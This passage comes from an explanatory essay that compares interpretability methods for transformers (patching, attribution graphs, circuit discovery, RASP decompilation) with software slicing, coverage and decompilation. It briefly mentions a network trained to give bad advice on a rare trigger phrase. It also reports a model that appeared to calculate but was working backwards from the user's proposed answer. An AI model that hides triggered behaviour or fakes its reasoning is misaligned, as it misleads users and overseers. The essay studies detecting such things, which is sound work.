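This component's activation is enough to restore 60 per cent of the difference. That figure is not the component's share of the computation, because the effects of separate components need not add up to 1. If either of two heads can supply the subject's number by itself, replacing the activation of either one may give an effect of 1. If a later layer depends on both heads, replacing one at a time may give 0 for each. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by also patching in the opposite direction, from "The parent" into the run on "The parents". Disrupting one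 head then does no damage if the other is sufficient, but does if both are necessary.

Patching is stronger than software reconnaissance in one way, because it changes the run and shows the effect, while reconnaissance only shows that some code ran while a function was in use. Patching is a working analogue of reconnaissance for finding which components carry the information that distinguishes two prompts. It is less good at explaining what a component does with that information. Wilde's team had five marked areas and still did not understand the mirroring function, and a researcher with a list of heads and their effects may be in the same position.

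Another drawback is the cost, since each component needs its own run and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons at every token. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly:

estimated change ≈ (v_first − v_second) · ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation differs by 2 between the prompts, and each unit adds 0.4 to the score difference, the estimate is 0.8. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons. The estimate can be poor if the network's response is far from linear. A common remedy is to average the gradients at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues instead calculate the gradients with the network's nonlinear operations replaced by linear approximations. This took one backward pass instead of ten and identified the important neurons more accurately.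 They checked in the original network that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

They also tried the method without pairs, by comparing each activation with zero. Their main conclusions held, which matters because researchers often don't know how to write a matching prompt. For example, "The parents are" has an obvious second version, but there is no obvious way to change a poem so that it removes only the model's sense of rhythm. Wilde had a similar problem with functions that nobody can switch off. Comparing with zero avoids this problem, but it also picks up components that contribute to every prompt.

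### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a component affects the output, but not the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show these steps for one prompt at a time. The graphs are closer to a trace than patching is, but they trace a substitute model instead of the network itself.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it imitates what an MLP layer computes. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

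Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Still, a replacement that predicts a different token on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining the original.

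They therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct on this prompt, and keep the attention shares A_ij and some scaling factors at their original values. The output now matches exactly. In the resulting graph, the nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from node *s* to feature *t* has the strength

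A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of *s* and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes words with D. It contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.8, the total is 4, and a fifth of it comes from a source that nobody can trace any further, because error terms have no incoming edges.

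Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers remove the less influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of the original nodes and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. People then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these support a feature for "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is partway through an acronym that already has its N.

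The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects what the attention heads attend to. The method leaves out this kind of effect because it holds the attention shares fixed. The same omission would remove half the explanation of an induction head. A graph could show that the head copied "Varga" to the end of the text, but not that it attended to "Varga" because that word followed "Tim". Later work has extended the graphs to cover attention.

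The replacement can match the original model exactly on one prompt but work differently, so the two may respond differently to a small change. The researchers therefore strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the network, unlike a program's trace, which records what happened.

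The yield is also limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of these insights would have been hard to get by reading the model's output. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* highlights a case where the model appeared to calculate a value such as cos(23423), but the graph suggested that it was guessing by working backwards from an answer the user had proposed.

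Arora and colleagues (2026) removed the need for error terms by building graphs from a model's own MLP neurons. They repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' studies on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. The method doesn't require training a transcoder, and it explains the network itself. However, because of superposition, a neuron's role on one prompt may be a poor guide to its role on another.

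### What the inputs miss

All these methods reveal only behaviour that the chosen inputs trigger. Software engineers can at least measure part of what they have missed by using code coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or other parts that a set of tests runs. Wilde's initial tests covered 63.4 per cent of the parts of the Fortran program. The parts they missed included a large, complex subroutine that seemed to run only if users entered settings the manual did not allow, so it was probably obsolete.

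Tests with high coverage can still miss bugs. A test can run the line `average = total / count` without revealing that the line fails when `count` is 0. Low coverage is more informative, because it gives maintainers a list of code that the tests never ran.

A system called DeepXplore applied the idea to neural networks. It measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input, and generates new inputs to raise this coverage. Zhang and colleagues write that higher coverage usually means a more robust network, and that training on the generated inputs can improve accuracy.

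Neuron coverage is only weakly comparable to code coverage. In the earlier example of superposition, French text activates the first neuron and computer code activates the second, so two test inputs give 100 per cent neuron coverage even though nobody has tested a recipe. An unused branch of a program contains instructions that have never run, but a neuron that has already been active may do something quite different in combination with other neurons. Measuring coverage of the features in a dictionary would be better here, although the result would depend on which dictionary researchers had trained.

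Experiments have also cast doubt on the measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images to increase coverage. The resulting images exposed fewer errors, looked less natural and produced a more lopsided mix of predictions. This is compatible with the finding that generated inputs are useful for training, since unusual examples can help a network even if the number of active neurons is a poor measure of how thoroughly it has been tested.

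The lack of a good coverage measure is a more serious problem than the size of the recordings. Suppose training has taught a network to give bad advice whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. Patching and attribution graphs could help explain this behaviour once somebody has found the phrase. Until then, they would show nothing unusual, and researchers would have no list of unused parts to suggest that their prompts had missed something. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that no test prompt had reached would be a clue, but the behaviour might not have its own expert.

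Static analysis does not depend on the choice of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between transcoder features without a prompt. These "global weights" were often harder to interpret than the graphs because they include connections between features that are rarely or never active together. The researchers still used them to work out how a model adds small numbers.

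## Can a network be sliced like a program?

Program slicing finds the statements in a program that can affect a chosen value. If an invoice shows the wrong total, a programmer can look at only the statements that can affect that total and ignore the rest. A slice can account for all inputs, while running the program shows only what it does on the inputs tried. A network can also be sliced exactly, but the result is nearly useless because almost every part of the network can affect any given output. Researchers therefore look for the parts that matter most, which is less reliable because it can leave out other parts that affect the output.

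### A slice by hand

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) starts from a slicing criterion, which is a statement and one or more variables. A slice is a smaller program, made only by deleting statements, in which those variables have the same values at that statement as in the original. The program below, shortened from an example in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994), calculates the sum and the product of the numbers from 1 to `n`. The criterion is the value of `product` at the end.

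| Line | Code | In the slice on `product`? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read(n)` | Yes, because line 4 uses `n` |
| 2 | `sum := 0` | No |
| 3 | `product := 1` | Yes, because line 6 uses this starting value |
| 4 | `for i := 1 to n do` | Yes, because it supplies `i` and controls line 6 |
| 5 | `sum := sum + i` | No |
| 6 | `product := product * i` | Yes, because it sets `product` |

We find the slice by working backwards. Line 6 sets `product`, using the value of `i` from line 4 and a starting value from line 3. These are data dependences, in which one statement uses a value that another has set. Line 6 also has a control dependence on line 4, because line 4 determines how many times line 6 runs. Line 4 uses `n` from line 1. None of these dependences lead back to lines 2 and 5, so the slice leaves them out. If `n` is 4, the original program and the slice both give 24.

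A slice is useful mainly because it shows which lines of a program cannot affect a given variable. The maintainer of the payroll program, for example, could take a slice on the variable that holds pension contributions. If the line that raises pay for employees with code 7 is not in the slice, changing that line cannot affect the contributions.

Weiser (1984), in a journal article also called *Program Slicing*, proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to solve the impossible problem of determining whether an arbitrary piece of code ever finishes. Slicing tools therefore follow every possible dependence. They may keep a statement that makes no difference, such as one that adds zero, but they do not delete a statement that makes a difference. This guarantee covers every input on which the original program halts.

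This kind of slice is called static because it has to work for all those inputs. Korel and Laski observed in *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1988) that people debugging a program usually have one failure to explain. They defined a dynamic slice, which has to preserve the value for only one input. If `n` is 0 in the program above, the loop never runs and line 3 alone gives the right product. The same slice would give the wrong product for any `n` above 1.

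Korel and Laski's example is a sorting program with 15 instructions. When the input is the list 2, 4, which is already in order, the dynamic slice for the second number contains only the instruction that reads the list and the one that prints it. A static slice has to keep much more because it must allow for every possible list and usually treats the list as a single variable.

### How much a slice leaves out

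*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) reports on every slice of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With the most precise tool, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. That is a considerable reduction, but a third of the largest program would still be about 45,000 lines. Slices were 50 per cent larger when the tool did not track which call had led into a function.

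Slicing barely shrinks some code. Weiser's first tool reduced a 380-line program to slices averaging 100 lines, but almost every slice of a 15-line matrix multiplication routine contained the whole routine, because nearly every statement contributed to the result. He noted that this was not true of all mathematical code, since another routine from the same library shrank from 67 lines to 25. Still, the matrix example suggests that neural networks may be hard to slice, because they consist largely of matrix multiplications.

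Weiser also had evidence that programmers slice programs mentally. He gave 21 experienced programmers three faulty programs of 75 to 150 lines, and they found 59 of the 63 bugs. Afterwards, he showed them fragments of about ten statements with the variable names changed and asked whether each had been in one of the programs. They recognised the slice for the faulty output in almost half the cases. They did not do significantly better with blocks of neighbouring lines, and they did much worse with an irrelevant slice or a fragment made from every third or fourth statement.

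Weiser concluded that each programmer had independently learned to slice. The evidence is indirect, since the test measured what the programmers remembered after debugging, not what they did during it. But memory for blocks of neighbouring lines cannot explain the result, because the relevant slice shared few statements with those blocks.

### Deleting lines and running the program again

A static slicer has to understand the programming language, which is a problem for systems written in several languages. Binkley, Gold and colleagues, in *ORBS*, avoid this with observation-based slicing, which tests deletions instead of analysing dependences:

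1. Add a line that records the chosen variable, run the program on a set of test inputs and save the values.
2. Delete a line. If the program no longer compiles, try deleting two or three neighbouring lines together.
3. Run the program again. If the recorded values are exactly the same, keep the deletion. Otherwise, restore the code.
4. Go through the program repeatedly until no further deletion works.

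The result is similar to a dynamic slice because it is checked only on the test inputs. Binkley and colleagues tried the method on bash, a widely used command-line program written in eight languages. They chose a value in its arithmetic code and sliced two files totalling 10,804 lines. The process took 42,793 compilations and almost six hours, and left 13 per cent of the lines.

An older shortcut, critical slicing, tests each line separately against the full program and then deletes all the lines that made no difference. It is cheaper, but 26 of its 37 slices in their comparison were invalid because they did not compile or gave different values. One of their examples shows why:

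`a = 1`

`b = 1`

`x = 5 / (a + b)`

Both variables start at 0, and the program later checks only whether `x` is positive. Deleting either of the first two lines leaves `x` positive, so each line seems unnecessary, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. Observation-based slicing avoids deleting both because it tests each deletion on the program left by the earlier ones. Which line survives depends on the order in which it tries them.

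### Slicing a network with eight weights

The same exercise on a network soon runs into trouble. The network below has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(2·x₁ + 0.1·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.1·x₁ + 1·x₂)

A = 3·h₁ + 0.2·h₂

B = 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂

Suppose the criterion is output A. Both hidden neurons can affect it, and both inputs can affect each hidden neuron. The static slice therefore contains six of the eight weights and leaves out only the two that lead to B. With ten layers of this size instead of two, the slice would still be correct, but it would contain 38 of the 40 weights.

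In a language model, a static slice on one prediction can also exclude all later text, because attention heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. Static slices might be more informative for the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which most weights are exactly zero. In an ordinary network, a useful slice has to leave out connections that affect the result only slightly, so someone has to choose how small an effect to ignore.

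Suppose we ignore any connection that supplies less than 5 per cent of a neuron's total. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2.1, h₂ is 1.1 and A is 6.52. h₂ supplies 0.22 of A's 6.52, or 3.4 per cent, so we ignore that connection. We also ignore the connection from x₂ to h₁, which supplies 0.1 of h₁'s 2.1, or 4.8 per cent. That leaves only the path from x₁ through h₁ to A.

| Input | A in the full network | A in the slice |
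|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6.52 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The slice's output is 8 per cent too low for the input used to make it, although the effect of each deletion was below the 5 per cent threshold. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate over many layers. For the input (0, 1), the slice reproduces none of the original output.

### NNSlicer

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a tool called NNSlicer. Its criterion is a set of inputs and one or more output neurons, such as the output for "truck" in a network that classifies photographs. The first two phases, profiling and forward analysis, carry out the subtraction described earlier to compute Δy for each neuron, the difference between its activation on a chosen input and its average over the training data. The third phase, backward analysis, starts at the chosen outputs and works back through the network, estimating how much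 each neuron and connection contributed.

For a neuron *n* that adds up weighted inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

contrib_i = CONTRIB_n · Δy_n · w_i · Δx_i

CONTRIB_n is the contribution the tool has already assigned to *n*, w_i is the weight of the connection, and Δx_i is the difference between the input's activation and its average. Suppose the inputs of the small network are never negative and average 0.5 each. The averages of h₁, h₂ and A are then 1.05, 0.55 and 3.26. For the input (1, 1), if A starts with a contribution of 1, the rule gives h₁ a contribution of 1 × 3.26 × 3 × 1.05 = 10.3 and h₂ a contribution of 1 × 3.26 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.36.

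Multiplying by Δy_n accounts for direction. If *n* is less active than usual, an input that pushes it up opposes that change and receives the opposite sign. The tool then discards the smallest contributions as long as their combined influence on *n* stays below a threshold, θ. It records each of the others as only +1 or −1, because their sizes are not comparable between different kinds of operation. It adds up these numbers over all the chosen inputs to the network, and the neurons and connections with nonzero totals form the slice. A neuron can therefore drop out of the slice if it helps on half of those inputs and hinders on the other half.

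Zhang and colleagues tested NNSlicer on three tasks, mainly with networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One was to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Using only normal images, they trained a simple classifier to predict a network's answer from the slice for each image. If the prediction differed from the network's actual answer, they treated the image as adversarial. Across 17 kinds of attack, this method caught every adversarial image, and 83 per cent of the images it flagged were adversarial. An earlier method based on paths through the network also caught them all, but only 67 per cent of the images it flagged were adversarial. Because the test paired each altered image with its original, NNSlicer must also have flagged about a fifth of the normal images, which would be too many false alarms where attacks are rare.

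They also removed the weights that mattered least for a chosen group of classes. With 55 per cent of the weights gone and no retraining, accuracy on those classes was still around 80 per cent. In the last test, they hid the half of the weights that mattered most for certain classes, to see whether someone who had stolen the rest could rebuild the network. Accuracy on those classes stayed below 10 per cent even after retraining on 50,000 images, compared with more than 30 per cent when they used other methods to choose which weights to hide.

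These results show that the slices contain weights that matter for the chosen outputs, but not that slices help people understand a network. Programmers originally wanted slices to help them understand programs. NNSlicer was slow, taking about nine minutes for one image in a network with 11 million weights, and it handled only convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

### Searching for circuits automatically

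Interpretability researchers have since developed tools that look for circuits in transformers automatically. These tools represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output to a later one. Like slicing tools, they are meant to reduce this graph to the part behind one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes several families of such methods.

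The best-known early method is ACDC, from 2023, which automates activation patching. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a measure of the output. "The parents" and "The parent" could be one such pair.
2. Start at the output and take one edge. Replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run.
3. If the output changes by less than a threshold, leave the edge out. Otherwise, restore it.
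4. Continue back towards the input until every edge has had its turn. The remaining edges are the circuit.

This closely resembles observation-based slicing, which also tries deletions one at a time, keeps those that do no harm and usually works from the end of the program to the beginning. The main difference is in the third step, where Binkley and colleagues accept a deletion only if the recorded values stay exactly the same, while ACDC allows a small change each time. Both methods look for a small part that is enough to reproduce a result on particular inputs. Neither determines which parts can affect the result, which is Weiser's broader question.

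Testing every edge separately takes many runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by applying the gradient estimate described earlier to every edge at once and keeping the edges with the highest scores. Its variant EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points. Edge pruning gives each edge an adjustable gate and trains all the gates together, with a penalty for leaving them open. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* uses trainable gates of this kind to shorten the programs it extracts. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides which edges to remove. The same policy found circuits for twelve behaviours of the small language model GPT-2, and for a thirteenth it had not been trained on.

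### Measuring a circuit

Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model receives corrupted values. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same scale as activation patching, where 0 is the output on the corrupted prompt and 1 is the full model's output on the original one. In the earlier example, the score for "are" minus the score for "is" was 3 for "The parents" and −2 for "The parent", so a circuit that gives a difference of 2.25 has a faithfulness of (2.25 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.85. The paper counts a circuit as faithful if it scores at least 0.85, but it reports circuit size at several thresholds because no single threshold is obviously right.

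*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes instead of choosing a threshold. It takes the area under the resulting curve, so a method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful. Final scores come from a private set of test examples. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on this benchmark, and other gradient-based methods score nearly as well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition using the benchmark did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

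A high score is weaker evidence than these rankings suggest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same discovery method. On one group of tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. On InterpBench, a collection of models built to contain known circuits, the figure was 2.5 to 16 per cent. In these cases, the method had already found a better circuit, but selecting for faithfulness would have rejected it. In one set of misranked pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit reduced performance on new examples by almost 12 percentage points on average.

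Automated circuit discovery is close to a working analogue of observation-based slicing, but its evidence is weaker. Binkley and colleagues can verify a slice by running it and checking whether the values match exactly. A circuit gets a graded score instead, and the wrong circuit can score well.

### Guarantees and prompts

The main thing a circuit lacks compared with a static slice is the guarantee that lets a maintainer rule out any statement outside the slice. A component outside a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 may contribute to the missing 15 per cent or matter on a prompt that nobody tried, so a researcher cannot rule it out.

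Software tools do not always offer such a guarantee either, since an observation-based slice is known to be right only on its test inputs. Some researchers are trying to prove properties of circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a patching-robust circuit, whose output must stay within a stated tolerance of the full network's for a given set of inputs. This must hold for every value the rest of the network could produce over a whole range of inputs, not just for a few samples. The guarantee applies only to the chosen inputs and range. Formal proofs about networks have also been hard to scale. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most such techniques could not handle the large networks of the time.

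Circuits also depend on the prompts. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* notes that they are usually tied to particular input lengths and templates. A circuit for "The parents are" may not explain how the model chooses a verb in a long question. Dynamic slices have the same limitation, but programmers still find them useful because they often want to explain a particular failure. A circuit can be useful in the same way if researchers do not present it as a full account of how the model handles verbs.

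One remedy is to find circuits for many prompts and combine them, but the combined circuit needs its own test. De Lucia, Harman and colleagues point out in *Unions of Slices are not Slices* that combining even two valid dynamic slices does not always produce a valid one. The same could happen with circuits, because a component from one circuit might lower the score on the other circuit's prompts while the component that normally offsets it is missing from both. Another check, used by the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), is to repeat the search on different samples of the data and see whether it finds the same circuit.

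### What takes the place of a missing part

When a programmer deletes a statement, it is clear what is gone, but when researchers remove a component from a network, they still have to put some value where its output used to be. They may use zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a corrupted prompt, and the choice can determine what they find.

Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 10 on every prompt and later layers rely on this. Replacing the activation with zero does a lot of damage, so the neuron seems essential, but replacing it with its average changes almost nothing, so the neuron seems irrelevant. Both results are correct because the network needs the neuron's constant output, even though the neuron carries no information about the prompt.

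*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from a search for circuits in a transformer that finds mathematical formulas to fit data. When the researchers replaced components with their averages, the circuits they found for addition and multiplication were empty, as if the model needed no components for either operation. One possible reason is that the averages still contained enough information to identify the operation. The researchers discarded these circuits and relied on replacement values from other inputs. *CircuitKIT* cites evidence that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

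Observation-based slicing has a similar problem. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, explain that it may delete the line `a = 0` if the memory assigned to `a` already contains zero. With another compiler, that memory might contain something else, and the line would stay. They compared slices of 69 C programs across different compilers and ways of running the code, and the slices differed in about a third of comparisons.

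To address this, they accepted a deletion only if it worked in several environments. Most slices stayed the same and most of the others became larger, but the slices also agreed more often. Interpretability researchers can likewise require a circuit to pass tests with several kinds of replacement. *CircuitKIT* supports this by reporting separate scores for corrupted values and for ablation. As with software, a circuit that has to pass more tests will probably tend to be larger.

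### Self-repair

Removing a component may have little effect because other components make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. It is the network's version of the two lines `a = 1` and `b = 1`, except that the replacement may become active only when something is missing. Suppose a later component *b* reads the output of an earlier component *a*:

b = ReLU(3 − a)

output = a + b

Normally *a* is 3, so *b* is 0 and *a* supplies the whole output. If we set *a* to 0, *b* rises to 3 and the output stays the same. A researcher who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the researcher instead removes *a* permanently before testing *b*, they would keep only *b*, which contributed nothing in the original run.

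Methods that remove edges can avoid this mistake. If we cut only the edge from *a* to the output, *b* still receives 3 from *a* and stays at 0, so the output falls to 0, which shows that *a* matters. Working backwards also helps. A search that starts near the output removes *b* first, while it is still inactive, and then cannot remove *a* without changing the output.

Some compensation occurs without a backup component, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly constant size before each layer processes it. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths of 3 and 4. Their combined length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the parts have lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the shorter part, rescaling gives the other a length of 1 instead of 0.8, so its influence grows by a quarter.

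Researchers can prevent this by keeping the scaling factors at their original values, as they do in attribution graphs. The test then measures a component's direct effect, which is the right quantity for explaining the original run. It is less useful for predicting the effect of permanently removing the component to stop an unwanted behaviour, because the rest of the network could then compensate.

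## Can trained weights be turned back into source code?

A maintainer can read a slice of a program because it is still source code. A circuit is only a smaller set of weights, so researchers need something like a decompiler to read it as a program. In 2026, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues presented one that turns some small transformers into programs of a few lines. Each of these transformers had learned a single, well-defined task, and whether the method would work on any part of a language model is an open question.

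### How a decompiler works

*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces decompilers back to the 1960s. In the 1990s, Cifuentes and colleagues organised decompilation like a compiler in reverse, and the stages they described are still central to current tools, according to *Decaf* (2026).

Suppose the payroll program contains this line:

`if (e->code == 7) e->pay = e->pay * 1.03;`

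The binary contains only the bytes of a few machine instructions. A decompiler works back from them roughly as follows, though real tools often move back and forth between stages:

1. Disassembly turns the bytes into instructions: compare the number 8 bytes into a record with 7, jump ahead if they differ, and otherwise multiply the number 16 bytes in by 1.03. The tool also has to work out where each function begins.
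2. Control-flow analysis groups the instructions into blocks and records which block can follow which. Here the jump can skip the block with the multiplication.
3. Data-flow analysis follows values from one instruction to the next. It shows that the number the program stores is the one it loaded, multiplied by 1.03.
4. Type recovery infers what kind of value each location holds. The multiplication is a floating-point instruction, so the value can have a fractional part, and the fixed distances of 8 and 16 bytes suggest fields in a record.
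5. Structuring replaces jumps with `if`, `while` and similar constructs. As *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) notes, tools fall back on `goto`, a bare jump, where necessary.

The result might be:

`if (a1->field_8 == 7) a1->field_16 = a1->field_16 * 1.03;`

This version does the same thing as the original, but the names `code` and `pay` are gone, as is any comment about a union agreement. Unless the compiler adds debugging information, the binary doesn't record them, and a tool can only guess. Some of the programmer's other choices can't be recovered from the binary either. The compiler could have produced the same instructions whether the original used 1.03 or a named constant, `RAISE`, and whether a loop elsewhere was written with `for` or `while`.

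Compilation also discards types, function boundaries and control structures, but it leaves evidence from which a tool can often infer them. The evidence can be poor. *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023) mentions variables that share a memory location, and jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs, which can make a decompiler miss a whole function.

A decompiler therefore recovers a program that could have produced the binary, but often not the original program. People can still check the recovered program by compiling it and comparing the new binary with the old one. In Decompetition, a system that Abusabha and Hwang describe, a decompilation is perfect only if the two binaries are byte-for-byte identical.

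### Which stages apply to a network

| Stage | What it recovers from a binary | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembly | Instructions and function boundaries | None needed, because the architecture is known |
| Control flow | Branches and loops | None in a dense transformer |
| Data flow | Which values reach which instructions | Finding the few connections that matter |
| Types | What kind of value a location holds | Finding out whether a vector describes tokens, positions or something else |
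| Structuring | `if`, `while` and other familiar constructs | Recognising a matrix as a familiar operation |

The first two stages do not apply, for different reasons. Researchers who have a model's weights normally know which numbers belong to which matrix, so they have nothing to disassemble. Control flow is missing because a dense transformer performs the same operations in the same order on every input of a given length, with no jumps to turn into `if` statements. If a network learned the payroll rule, it would probably represent the condition in its data, by computing a number that is high for code 7 and low for other codes and using it to scale the raise. Mixture-of-experts models have a kind of branch because a router selects which experts run.

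The other three stages have counterparts in neural networks, but they are harder than in software. Data flow is harder to trace because nearly every component can affect every later one. Recovering types and structure requires choosing a language to translate into. C is a poor choice because it consists largely of branches and loops, which transformers lack.

### A language for transformers

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), a RASP program starts with `tokens`, the input sequence, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. `select` compares positions and marks which ones each position should read from, and `aggregate` collects values from the marked positions. These two operations correspond to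 attention. Other operations change the value at each position separately and correspond to MLP layers.

For example, these two lines reverse a word:

`flip = select(indices, length - 1 - indices, ==)`

`reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

When the program reverses "cat", position 0 selects position 2 and receives "t", position 1 selects itself, and position 2 receives "c". Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on such tasks and compared their attention with the RASP programs. The match varied and was only partial for reversal. Even if a transformer could run a program, training won't necessarily produce it.

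Lindner, Kramár and colleagues then wrote *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It encodes each `select` in the matrices of an attention head and builds MLP layers that work as lookup tables. Because their source programs are known, the resulting networks are useful test cases for interpretability tools. They are also unusually tidy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their attention heads make all-or-nothing selections and that the networks often have more layers than they need.

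A compiler makes it easy to produce training data for a decompiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs by combining operations whose inputs and outputs fit together. They compiled the programs with Tracr and trained a model to predict each program from the resulting weights. The model reproduced the original program exactly in more than 30 per cent of cases and produced a functionally equivalent one in more than 70 per cent. But Tracr always translates programs in the same way, which gives the model a pattern to learn that ordinarily trained weights don't have.

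Friedman, Wettig and Chen avoided this problem in 2023 by changing the training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that they restricted a transformer so that whatever it learned would translate directly into a program. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS, which extracts Python code from small recurrent networks. These networks are an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward. MIPS converts the state into whole numbers or bits and searches for simple formulas that describe how it changes. A transformer has no such state, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. None of this work could decompile an ordinary trained transformer.

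### Rewriting a transformer exactly

The method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* does work on ordinary transformers of the GPT-2 type. It first rewrites the entire network as a program and then shortens it. The language is a new dialect, D-RASP, with four main operations:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score, α(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ · A · v_k(s). Here v_q and v_k are variables, such as the token at each position, and A is a matrix that is part of the program.
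- `aggregate` turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, as an attention head does, and takes the weighted average of another variable.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP layer.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

A program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token or position. The original RASP marks positions as selected or not, whereas D-RASP allows any mixture of positions, which makes an exact translation possible.

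One obstacle is layer norm, a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their spread:

γ · (x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance of the entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights. Because σ² depends on the entire vector, every part of the stream affects the size of every other part, and nobody can treat the parts separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant γ′ can stand in for γ divided by the spread, with a negligible effect on what the network does:

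γ′ · (x − x̄) + β

They call this the linear layer norm assumption. They prove that if it holds, a D-RASP program exists that gives exactly the same output as the network, and that this program can be calculated from the weights.

The proof multiplies out the network's sums. At the start, the residual stream is E · `token` + P · `pos`, where E and P are the matrices that assign a vector to each token and position. A head in the first layer compares two such sums, so the result has four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) does. Each term becomes a `select`. The term that compares tokens with tokens uses the matrix A = Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · E, which has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A person can read each entry of A as how strongly one token attends to another, but can't interpret the entries of W_Q and W_K by themselves. This is the method's version of type recovery, because each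 variable now describes tokens or positions instead of unlabelled dimensions.

The drawback is the program's length, because every path through the network gets its own variable. With four heads per layer and a separate function for each input to an MLP layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer compares each of the 2,000 variables from the third layer with all 2,000, so the four heads alone need about 16 million `select` lines. The complete program for a four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network.

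### Shortening the program

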